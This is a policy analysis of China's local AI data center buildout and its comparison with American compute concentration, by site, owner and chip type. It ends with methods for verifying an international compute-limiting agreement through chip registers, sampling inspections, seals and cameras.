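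Host regions are at a disadvantage on tax. In 2022 Wang proposed that eastern and western cities share GDP and tax revenue from the program, presumably because a server hall in Gansu earns money for a company registered in Shanghai. The 2024 plan encouraged eastern and western regions to form pairs and set up "compute enclaves", in which one region's computing capacity is located in another. Chongqing has a similar arrangement with Xinjiang, in the far west. The city's June 2026 plan supports companies that build clusters of at least 10,000 chips at a joint base in Xinjiang, and it sets a target of 100,000 PFLOPS of available AI compute by 2027. The plan covers capacity inside and outside the city, so an inspector could not assume that all the compute in Chongqing's total was located there.

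Direct grants to builders are often small. Yuzhong, a central district of Chongqing, pays a single grant of up to 2 million yuan per project. Beijing E-Town (北京经济技术开发区) refunds up to 10 percent of the price of domestic AI servers, with a cap of 10 million yuan, according to its application guide, *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南*. At the full 10 percent rate, a buyer would reach the cap before paying for two of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems at ChinaTalk's price of $8 million each.

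State investment funds provide additional support. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi, set up a 2 billion yuan "guidance fund" to invest in industries it wants to develop. 张 and 徐 (2026) report that the fund has paid out 1.085 billion yuan, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, and that the city also offers compute subsidies and rewards for electricity use.

Most of the money for local computing centers is borrowed. City-owned investment companies bear the cost of most of these centers, according to *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Many of these companies were already deep in debt before they bought any servers. Provinces can also issue special-purpose bonds, which finance projects that should earn enough to repay them. A half-empty computing center cannot earn enough, so the local government has to repay the debt.

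### Green power as an attraction

The 80 percent rule for green electricity gives the inland hubs an advantage, because much of China's wind and solar power is there. In March 2025 the central government said that the share for new hub sites should rise further, according to the news site 环球网. The five-year energy plan of June 2026 goes beyond quotas. The previous plan mentioned data centers as infrastructure to build, whereas the new one treats computing as a load for the electricity system to plan around, as Ma (2026) points out in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* The new plan also promotes "green direct connection", which ties a data center directly to a wind or solar farm.

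Inland provinces often have to switch off wind and solar farms because the grid can't use their output. A nearby data center would buy some of that power, and Ma argues that Beijing wants this demand partly because solar panel exports are causing resentment abroad. Data centers can absorb only a limited amount of the surplus, though, because they use between 0.9 and 2.7 percent of China's electricity, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Claims that computing is green also need to be checked against the local power supply. Jiujiang promotes green computing and is applying for a direct-connection pilot, but 88 percent of the electricity its larger power companies generated in 2025 came from thermal plants, which in China mostly burn coal.

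Rich cities can be selective. Shanghai invited proposals for data centers in 2022, but 上海市经济信息化委 (2022) required each project to have at least 18 MW of racks and, for each kilowatt, to produce or support 200,000 yuan of revenue and 10,000 yuan of tax a year. The smallest eligible project would have to produce or support 3.6 billion yuan of revenue and 180 million yuan of tax a year. A company that can't promise that will be more welcome in Gansu, or in a county in a neighboring province that wants the investment.

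### Towns and counties join in

By 2026 the competition had reached places few Chinese investors had heard of. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) found that some major cities were losing new projects to towns and counties. Shatian, a coastal town in Dongguan, plans to build a 9,000-acre data and computing park on a barren island by 2030, at a cost of 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion). Jiashan, a county in Zhejiang that borders Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data center.

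The first phase of the Jiashan center has a capacity of 15,000 PFLOPS, and the finished center will have twice that. Local officials told reporters that it would outpace traditional American supercomputers. The comparison is probably misleading, since supercomputer rankings use a more demanding 64-bit format. If the Jiashan figure is for 16-bit operations, the finished center would hold about 30,000 H100e and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a little under four months at a third of its peak speed. A verifier would therefore have to consider some county-level projects.

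Other announcements are less substantial than they look. Qingyang started work in July on a 5.1 billion yuan computing center designed for 100,000 chips, according to 虎嗅网. At ChinaTalk's price for Huawei's systems, that many chips would cost about 14 billion yuan, so the announced budget would buy roughly a third of them even if all of it went to chips. 虎嗅网 also mentions a center in Guangzhou where work stopped entirely early in the year, after the company behind it ran out of money.

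虎嗅网 blames the way officials translate national goals into local measures. Local officials report progress toward Beijing's goal of self-sufficiency in computing as money invested, racks installed and PFLOPS. Companies care about how many hours their chips are working and what it costs to run a model. The two sets of measures aren't linked, so a project can do well in official reports even if its chips are often idle or its models cost too much to run.

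### Guizhou's debts

Guizhou has been attracting data centers the longest, and its record is mixed. Its economy grew by an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second slowest in the country, according to researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese institute, quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026). In 2024 the institute ranked the province 30th for debt relative to revenue and 27th for debt relative to GDP, with the most heavily indebted provinces ranked last. The Strategist concludes that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centers despite the subsidies.

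Data centers explain only part of this debt, because the province also borrowed heavily for roads and bridges. Residents near the centers in Gui'an New Area were positive when reporters visited in July, citing better roads, two new universities and jobs close to home. But a data center needs few workers once it is running, and the technology companies that Guizhou hoped would follow have mostly stayed in the east.

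### Empty racks and full ones

In late 2024 China had nearly 150 AI computing centers in operation and almost 400 more under construction or planned, according to a report in the state-run Science and Technology Daily that Irene and Nick cite. The newspaper described one center of about 1,000 chips that a western city had built more than 20 kilometers outside town. Less than half of its rack space was filled, and the installed servers were less than 30 percent used, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. Running the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year.

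President Xi Jinping has also criticized the trend, asking at a high-level Party meeting whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. Construction continued, and by June 2026 more than 500 AI computing centers were in use, with almost 400 others planned or under construction, according to official figures in 虎嗅网's article. If the 2024 and 2026 counts use the same definition, almost all the centers planned or under construction in 2024 opened within 18 months, and about as many new projects replaced them.

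Estimates of how busy these centers are vary with the method. The research institute of Inspur, a server maker, puts average use at about 30 percent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, counted 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, of which customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. But about 430,000 chips could provide 3.8 billion hours in a year. According to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), China's official total at the end of 2025 was 1,590 EFLOPS. At 16 bits, that equals about 2 million Ascend 910Cs. CAICT's figure therefore probably leaves out most of the country's chips, perhaps including those that the big technology companies run for themselves, which are likely to be the busiest. Alibaba's chief executive has told investors that hardly a chip in its cloud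 servers is idle.

The claim that up to 80 percent of China's data centers are idle comes from a JPMorgan report. 观察者网's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) objects that the number mixes ordinary data centers with AI computing centers. It also distinguishes five measures that people call "utilization": whether racks contain equipment, whether the equipment is switched on, how heavily the chips are used, how much of that use is useful training, and whether anyone pays for it. A center can therefore have full racks but sell little of its computing power.

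Demand for AI computing has risen quickly in 2026. CCPIT (2026), a trade promotion body, cites official figures showing that Chinese AI models processed more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March, up more than 40 percent in three months. The country's AI computing capacity grew by 37 percent in six months using Guangming Online's June total of 2,185 EFLOPS, or by 54 percent using 虎嗅网's 2,450. Token growth and capacity growth are only roughly comparable, because newer models can need less computing per token. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that an executive at Tencent's cloud business, which sells computing, told a conference in November that demand was growing three times as fast as supply.

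That growth has absorbed only part of the surplus. Customers want large clusters of advanced chips, and Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that these are scarce while some older and weaker capacity is still underused. This is partly because software doesn't run well on the chips and customers are poorly matched to centers. Everlyn and colleagues also find high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity, which they attribute to the industry having started out renting small spaces to many customers. Location also matters. China Mobile's racks in Qingyang are mostly full, but 虎嗅网 describes another western park where a new hall for 100,000 domestic chips was less than 20 percent full.

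Idle chips would still matter to an agreement on compute because their owners could use them later, but empty racks would matter much less. A verifier who relied on announced capacity would confuse the two.

Beijing has tried to stop the waste by limiting new construction. In 2023 it called for closer scrutiny of projects in areas where less than half the rack space was filled. The 2024 plan in principle barred such cities from planning new clusters or large data centers if they already had one that had been running for at least a year. It also encouraged them to merge small, inefficient sites. But the ban doesn't cover small data centers, which Chinese regulators define as those with fewer than 3,000 standard racks, or 7.5 MW. At the power consumption of Huawei's CloudMatrix, a site just below that limit could hold about 4,800 Ascend 910C chips, the equivalent of about 3,800 H100s.

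## Where AI chips sit in China and in the United States

China had 60 AI computing centers in 2023, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025). By June 2026 it had more than 500. This growth is weak evidence that the industry is scattered, because one campus can hold more chips than a hundred small halls.

Compute can also be dispersed in several ways, each of which creates different work for an inspector. If it is spread across many sites, the inspector has more places to visit. If it belongs to many owners, more companies have to hand over records. A mix of chip types requires more tools and expertise. When many local governments approve, fund or own the centers, the records are held in many offices, some of which may be reluctant to share them. China is not more dispersed than the United States on every one of these measures.

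### How much compute each country has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate for China. It adds up legally imported chips, smuggled chips, chips designed by Chinese firms, and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. All figures are in H100 equivalents (H100e), which compare chips by their peak speed in the 8-bit format.

| Source of the compute | Estimate | Range |
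|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| All chips inside China | 1,816,000 | 1.1 to 3.0 million, adding the ends of the ranges above |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports, because the sellers are public companies that file accounts. The smuggling figure comes partly from a simulation that picks each unknown at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times. That figure is sensitive to new evidence. After news of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, the median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

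A second ChinaTalk writer worked backward from the computing that Chinese models need and also got about 2.8 million. The two estimates could agree by luck because both methods have large errors, and ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude.

Official figures are fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for chips inside China. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports that China had 788 EFLOPS in June 2025, measured in the 16-bit format. The official total a year later, two months after the date of ChinaTalk's estimate, is higher by exactly the growth rate that officials announced. It is therefore almost certainly in 16 bits too, and would convert to about 2.2 million H100e.

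More than a third of the compute ChinaTalk counts is outside China. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle operates with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use this capacity for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such distances. A reader commented on the article that distance is no real barrier to training and that China's limits on exporting user data matter more. The reader's argument is stronger, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with one another inside the building, and the developer can monitor the run from anywhere.

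The United States has roughly ten times as much compute as China has at home. The research group Epoch AI maps AI data centers from satellite images and permits, and by September 2026 its map covered 44 percent of the world's AI compute (*AI data centers*). Globaia (2026), which republishes the data, shows 13.9 million H100e at the mapped sites that month, implying about 32 million worldwide. If the United States held the 70 percent share that Tao cites for 2025, it would have about 22 million. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, which falls between the ratios that include and exclude China's rented chips.

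### The official ranking of provinces

CAICT, a government research institute, published data in 2025 on how China's data centers are distributed. Hebei came first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven of these ten are on the coast or around the capital.

Irene and Nick conclude from the ranking that Chinese companies build data centers where American ones might put a warehouse, on cheaper land just outside a rich city. Beijing's demand goes to Hebei, Shanghai's to Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Anhui, and Shenzhen's to the poorer parts of Guangdong. Irene and Nick propose changing the official slogan to "Eastern Data, 45 Minutes Outside the City Compute". They attribute the pattern to workers as well as customers, since data centers need electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers. A 2021 industry report found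 87.5 percent of China's data center staff in the country's north, east and south.

Hebei fits this description well. The city of Zhangjiakou has one cluster in Huailai, a county on Beijing's border, where Sinocities found large Tencent and Chindata data centers and China Mobile and China Unicom building sites. Alibaba and the data center company GDS are farther north, in Zhangbei county.

CAICT's list covers data centers in general, including those that store files or run websites, and Irene and Nick give the order of the provinces without their capacities. A province could therefore be first on the list and still have few AI chips. The staffing figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese statistics normally count Inner Mongolia as part of north China.

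### Ulanqab

Most of the evidence against the exurban account comes from one city, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. By the end of 2025 it had attracted 84 data center projects worth more than 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), most of them for AI, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). By August the number was 89.

The largest site there that outsiders have measured belongs to VNET, a Chinese data center company. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that four of its buildings hold 123,000 H100e of Huawei chips and that ByteDance may own and use the chips. VNET says the campus is for training large language models. Epoch AI expects it to reach 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027.

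On 6 August 2026 Envision, a Chinese green energy company, opened a campus nearby that it calls the world's largest single AI computing facility. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the building covers 120,000 square meters and has room for 1 million chips, with 2 GW of power planned. Envision also promises at least 1 million petaflops, which is about 1 million H100e at 16 bits and more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

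Envision has described what the building can hold, but most of the campus is probably still empty. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips to all customers by the end of March. A full campus would need more than that. Cottier and Bye also searched China's main hubs for the largest AI sites and did not name Envision's among the leaders.

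The Chinese AI startup DeepSeek's plans are even less certain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people interviewed by Bloomberg, reports that the company intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The chips would run models for users, and DeepSeek has no current plan to train on them. The delivery schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the roughly 1 GW site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 and that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. In August, China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026) cited sources who said that DeepSeek and the city of Ulaanqab had talked but committed to nothing, and that DeepSeek was renting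 a limited amount of equipment from local providers.

DeepSeek's plan is smaller than its chip count suggests. Epoch AI's forecast for another Huawei site implies that a 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100. The 160,000 planned chips would then provide about 78,000 H100e, less than VNET already has.

The data centers already running in Inner Mongolia weaken Irene and Nick's suggestion that the western centers mainly run models for a sparse local population. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both train models on servers there, China Daily reports, and neither company is from the province. The province's two largest known sites, VNET's in Ulanqab and Huawei's in Horinger, near Hohhot, together hold about 204,000 H100e, or 11 percent of ChinaTalk's total for chips inside China. In Hebei, the top-ranked province, Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates just 32,000 at Alibaba's campus.

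Irene and Nick are still right that companies want to be near rich cities. Ulanqab is 350 kilometers from Beijing, and data takes 4 milliseconds to travel there and back, according to Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub*. Electricity costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The city is far enough out for cheap wind power and close enough to serve the capital, an advantage that Gansu and Ningxia don't share. Ulanqab's success shows that one part of the inland program works, but it is weaker evidence about Qingyang.

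Counting signed projects would greatly exaggerate that success. According to China Daily, Ulanqab's contracts cover more than 5 million standard racks. At 2.5 kilowatts each, those racks would total more than 12.5 GW, compared with 15.1 GW for all 96 sites that Epoch AI covers worldwide. VNET's operating buildings have a capacity of 221 MW.

### What share the largest sites hold

An agreement may cover only large sites, so the share of a country's compute at those sites matters more than the number of sites. Huawei's Horinger campus is the most closely studied in China. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of its cooling equipment that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older Ascend 910B chips in August 2026. That comes to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

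The campus therefore held about 4.5 percent of the 1.8 million H100e inside China. That total is ChinaTalk's from April, and China has added chips since, so the true share in August was lower. Against the official June total of 2.2 million, the share was 3.7 percent.

VNET's site is larger than Horinger, and its 123,000 H100e would be 6.8 percent of ChinaTalk's total. Cottier and Bye think a third site, Huawei's in Wuhu, Anhui province, probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger. If it matches, the three sites together hold about 16 percent of the total.

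The remaining 84 percent is spread over the other 500 or so centers, which average about 3,000 H100e each. A center of that size, running at a third of its peak speed, would need about three years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent have much larger clusters, and many local centers are much smaller. Still, the average suggests that most of the centers on the official count could not train a leading model alone in a useful time.

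### Petaflops in different formats

For smaller sites, the only public number is usually the one in a local government's announcement. Jiashan's first phase has 15,000 petaflops, which equals 15,000 H100e if the officials meant 16-bit operations and about 7,500 if they meant 8-bit ones, because an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

Officials normally measure AI compute at 16 bits, which favors the larger number, but the project's budget favors the smaller one. If the center uses Huawei's CloudMatrix systems at about $8 million each, the hardware for the finished project's 30,000 petaflops would cost about 5.3 billion yuan at 16 bits or 2.8 billion at 8 bits. The whole project, including the building, is supposed to cost 5 billion yuan. The center may use other chips or pay less for them, so this doesn't settle the question.

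National plans use a third format. Hanso gives China's 2025 target as 300 EFLOPS at 32 bits, which can't be compared directly with the 788 EFLOPS of AI compute that Tao reports for June of that year. An H100 is about 15 times slower at 32 bits than at 16, so 300 EFLOPS is 300,000 H100e if measured at 16 bits and 4.5 million if measured at 32. The target also included ordinary servers.

A verifier who added up provincial announcements would thus be adding numbers in different units.

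### American campuses

The largest American sites are about ten times the size of the largest Chinese ones. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first by compute, with 1,112,000 H100e. It is in Memphis, Tennessee, and belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of SpaceX.

| Site | State | Owner of the chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
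| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Google Pryor (North) | Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 |

As a share of the national total, the largest American sites are no larger than China's. Colossus 2 holds about 5 percent of the estimated 22 million H100e in the United States, while Horinger holds 4.5 percent of China's total and VNET's site holds 6.8 percent. The top three American sites together hold about 13 percent, compared with perhaps 16 percent for the top three in China. The estimates are too uncertain for that difference to be meaningful, but there is no sign that American compute is more concentrated in a few sites.

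Absolute sizes matter more for an agreement, because the threshold would probably be a number of chips or operations, not a percentage. A site with 100,000 H100e running at a third of peak speed could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in five weeks. In a June 2026 table of large sites, Epoch AI expected 28 in the United States to have reached that size by the start of September. In China, VNET's site had reached that size. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI expects another building to bring the Horinger site to 104,000 H100e in December. Wuhu may also be near 100,000. At that threshold, inspectors would have far more sites to visit in the United States than in China.

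The gap will probably widen. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, around when Horinger reaches 141,000.

The top five American sites are in five different states, while two of China's top three are in Inner Mongolia. Of the 96 sites that Epoch AI covers, 14 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. In the June table, Texas has about 18 percent of mapped American computing capacity, Tennessee and Ohio have 15 percent each, and Indiana has 11 percent.

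Virginia has more data centers than any other state, but most of them were built for ordinary internet and cloud services. The June table included only one Virginia site, which had less than 1 percent of the compute. Epoch AI has since mapped several more, so Virginia's true share is higher.

### Why American sites cluster

American AI companies build where they can get electricity. Many new sites are near major power lines and fiber routes in the Midwest and South, according to Epoch AI. The five largest are all about 2,000 kilometers or more from Silicon Valley, much farther than Ulanqab is from Beijing. This is in a sense "East Data, West Compute" in the opposite direction, without a national plan.

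U.S. state governments compete for these projects mainly through tax breaks. Most states, including Virginia and Texas, have exempted data center equipment from sales tax. Texas's state sales tax is 6.25 percent, so an exemption on the Nvidia hardware in the 400 MW site that ChinaTalk modeled would save about $860 million. That is nearly five times what three years of half-price electricity would save a Huawei site of the same size in China.

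Residents have fought data centers over electricity bills, water and noise, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the domestic constraints that are tightening. Local resistance can stop a campus or move it to the next county, but so far it has not made companies build smaller, as the record sizes show. The large technology companies are spending about $670 billion this year on compute clusters and can afford to look elsewhere.

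### Who owns the chips

The American sites in Epoch AI's June table total about 9.2 million H100e, using its projections for 1 September. Five companies owned about 86 percent of this compute, with Google at 23 percent, Microsoft at 18, Meta at 17, SpaceXAI at 15 and Amazon at 13. Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave had about 5 percent each.

The table covers less than half of American compute and is biased toward large sites, so the five companies' share of the total is probably lower than their share in the table. The difference may be small, since they also own many smaller data centers.

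The companies that use the chips are a different group from those that own them. Anthropic uses sites owned by Amazon, SpaceXAI and the cloud company Fluidstack, and it shares Colossus 2 with two other users. OpenAI trains and runs its models on chips owned by Microsoft and Oracle. Inspectors who wanted to know what the chips were being used for would have to deal with both owners and users, though both groups are small.

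No comparable breakdown exists for China. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger. Epoch AI marks ByteDance's ownership in Ulanqab as speculative. China Daily lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, the three state telecom operators and the Agricultural Bank of China among the organizations with computing facilities in Inner Mongolia. The oil company Sinopec and the carmaker XPeng use the region's computing power to develop models.

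City-owned investment companies own many of the smaller centers, so China almost certainly has more owners of AI compute than the United States. A few large firms, most likely ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the telecom operators, could still hold most of China's compute. If they hold two-thirds of it, a verifier could cover most of the country's capacity through fewer than ten companies, and would need the hundreds of small owners mainly for the rest. Two-thirds is a guess, because nobody has published the actual share.

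### Which chips they are

Based on ChinaTalk's figures, Nvidia chips, legal and smuggled, make up roughly 49 percent of the compute inside China, assuming nearly all of the smuggled chips are Nvidia's, and Huawei chips make up roughly 39 percent. The remaining 12 percent comes from other designers, including AMD and nine Chinese companies that ChinaTalk could count. The largest of the nine is Alibaba's T-Head, and the smallest is Biren, which had shipped about 12,000 chips.

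The United States also has a mix of AI chips. Google uses its own processors, called TPUs, and Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, while Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI mostly buy from Nvidia. If all of Google's and Amazon's sites in the June table run only their own chips, more than a third of mapped American compute does not use Nvidia hardware. But chip types follow ownership, so an inspector at a Google site knows roughly which chips to expect.

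Nvidia's chips come in more versions in China than in the United States because the company redesigned them each time Washington tightened its export rules. Chinese buyers legally acquired about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s, not counting newer smuggled models. The versions differ in speed and paper trail, and the smuggled chips, which make up a quarter of the country's compute, have no reliable paper trail.

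The H20 also shows that H100e leaves out memory. The chip makes up about a third of the legally imported and domestic chips in ChinaTalk's count but only 12 percent of the compute inside China, because its rated speed is low. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, since it has plenty of fast memory. A rule written in H100e would give little weight to 1.5 million of these chips.

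China has many more chips for an inspector to count than its H100e total suggests. Its legal imports and Chinese-designed chips alone come to about 4.4 million units, averaging 0.3 H100e each. China has less than a tenth of America's compute, but it needs more chips for each unit of compute, which makes the physical count harder.

### What local governments have to do with it

Provinces, cities and counties are more involved in China's data centers than American states and counties are in theirs. VNET, a private data center operator, announced its campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, at a signing ceremony with the city government and Shandong Hi-Speed Holdings, which the government of the coastal province of Shandong controls through a state-owned parent. ByteDance may also be connected to the site.

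Local officials can also want things that Beijing does not publicly support. Bloomberg found that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved data centers whose plans relied on Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The 39 projects, some of them in other regions, planned to use more than 115,000 of these chips in total. The approvals don't prove that the chips arrived, but they do mean that some local offices may have files naming the hardware and its address.

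American local governments have similar files, many of them public. In 2024 a development authority in Fulton County, Georgia, approved $700 million of AI hardware for X Corp's data center in Atlanta, through a type of bond that Georgia counties use to grant property tax relief. According to the notes in Globaia's copy of the data, Business Insider later reported, from papers submitted to the authority, that the cluster had 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 A100s. Epoch AI took completion dates for a Microsoft site in San Antonio from the Texas state register of building projects.

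Those American governments approve and subsidize sites but seldom own the chips. In China, a city may regulate a site, subsidize it, act as its landlord and, through its investment company, own the chips. The extent of government involvement is the clearest difference between the two countries.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compute inside the country | About 1.8 million H100e (ChinaTalk, April 2026) | About 22 million H100e (from Epoch AI's data, September 2026) |
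| Largest site's share | 4.5% (Horinger) to 6.8% (VNET) | About 5% (Colossus 2) |
| Sites of 100,000 H100e or more, September 2026 | 1 known | About 28 |
| Ownership | Many owners, shares unknown | Five companies own about 86% of the compute at large mapped sites |
| Chip designers | Nvidia 49%, Huawei 39%, others 12% | Nvidia first, then Google and Amazon |
| Local government's role | Approves, subsidizes and often owns | Approves and subsidizes |

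AI chips are more widely spread across governments in China than in the United States, and very probably across owners and chip versions too. Whether they are also spread across more sites depends on how large a site must be to count. The United States has far more large sites, while China seems to have more small ones, which a high threshold would leave out.

### Gaps in the data

Even the best estimates of a site's compute can change a lot without any new construction. Epoch AI's June table put Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at about 130,000 H100e, but its July page puts it at 32,000. The June figures for earlier dates are also about four times the July ones, which suggests that Epoch changed the chip type it assumed, not that the buildings changed. Zhangbei, with H20 chips, looks much like Horinger, with Huawei chips, from above and has almost the same power capacity, but it has only about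 40 percent of the compute.

Figures for American sites are also subject to revision. In June, Epoch AI expected Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio to pass 1 million H100e by October, but in November the campus was not among the five largest. Either construction slowed or the estimate changed, and Ohio's share of the mapped compute is lower than the June table suggests.

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI clusters but publishes its entries for China only in anonymous form, with names and links removed and values rounded to one significant figure. Outside researchers can use these entries to study the spread of cluster sizes but not to check an individual site.

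The four Chinese campuses that Epoch AI documents best are Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and VNET's site in Ulanqab. If Wuhu holds as much as Horinger, the four together hold roughly 320,000 H100 equivalents, about a sixth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China. The American sites in the June table hold about 40 percent of the compute in the United States.

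## Inspecting declared chips at many sites

If China and the United States agreed to limit compute, each would give the other a list of its AI sites. At each site, inspectors would compare the declaration with the building, count the chips, and install seals and cameras. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice with these methods. The hardest part is establishing what the chips have computed, which is a new task for inspectors.

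### The declaration

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the declaration into two parts. Owners of large clusters report which chips they have, and users report their models, data and code. The list of chips is less sensitive. It could also be used as a list of targets, but so could the nuclear base locations that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other. The report on use contains a company's most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues want verifiers to test it without being able to read it.

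The most detailed draft of a chip register comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward AI smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would give each state 120 days to list the location, type, number and connections of its chips, with serial numbers where possible. The state would update the list every 90 days, and would announce any transfer of chips 14 days ahead and wait for an international technical body to approve it. The transfer rule matters most when sites are scattered, because a state with 150 halls could otherwise move the same chips from hall to hall ahead of the inspectors.

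### Counting the chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes physical inspection as deployable now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Video could save some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates in-person visits as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established and invasive only during setup. Alternatively, an auditor could direct an employee who walks through the building with a camera, which might be enough for a county computing center with a few hundred chips.

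Inspectors can check a state's chip register by random sampling, without reading every serial number. Suppose the state has secretly removed 5 percent of the chips on the register. If inspectors pick chips at random from the whole register and go to look at them, each pick has a 5 percent chance of exposing the gap, and 59 picks have a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). These odds are the same whether the missing chips came from one hall or a hundred. Inspectors would also visit at most 59 sites, however many the state has.

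Inspectors need to be able to detect when enough chips for a forbidden training run are missing. An H100 running at 35 percent of its peak 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so a 10²⁶ FLOP run of that length needs about 33,000 H100s. That is 1.5 percent of China's 2.2 million H100e but only 0.15 percent of the roughly 22 million in the United States. If inspectors pick chips at random, with faster chips more likely to be picked, a 95 percent chance of detecting that many missing chips requires about 200 picks in China and 2,000 in the United States, even though American sites are much larger.

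Randomly checking chips on the register can reveal that some are missing from their site, but it can't reveal chips that the state never registered. Inspectors would also need identifiers that are hard to copy, or an operator could attach the right serial numbers to the wrong hardware.

### Seals and cameras

A chip count is reliable only until the inspectors leave. After that, seals show whether anyone has opened a server, and cameras record who went near it. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, as nuclear inspectors do. They also suggest checking a building's design during construction to prevent hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

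The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in place worldwide, according to a passage that Scher and colleagues quote. China's legally imported and Chinese-designed chips alone number about 4.4 million. At eight chips per server, they would fill 550,000 servers, and sealing each server would take about 24 times as many seals as the IAEA uses. Sealing whole racks or rooms would take far fewer, but a technician replacing one faulty chip would then break the seal on every other chip in that rack or room.

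The number of sites is less of a problem. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and China has about 500 AI computing centers. Scher and colleagues want continuous verification at every declared site, citing the US nuclear regulator's practice of posting two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Two at each Chinese center would be about 1,000 inspectors. Assuming each costs $300,000 a year, the total would be about $300 million a year, roughly the price of 38 of Huawei's CloudMatrix systems.

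### What the chips have been doing

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. They designed these layers for projects that use thousands of chips for months, even if the chips are in many places. The last column of the table is an assessment of how more sites would affect each method.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness | Effect of more sites |
|---|---|---|---|
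| Security features in the chip | The chip signs a record of the code and data it ran | Researchers have repeatedly broken such features | Small, if the chips already have them |
| Network taps | Devices log a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned network hardware | More devices to install and guard |
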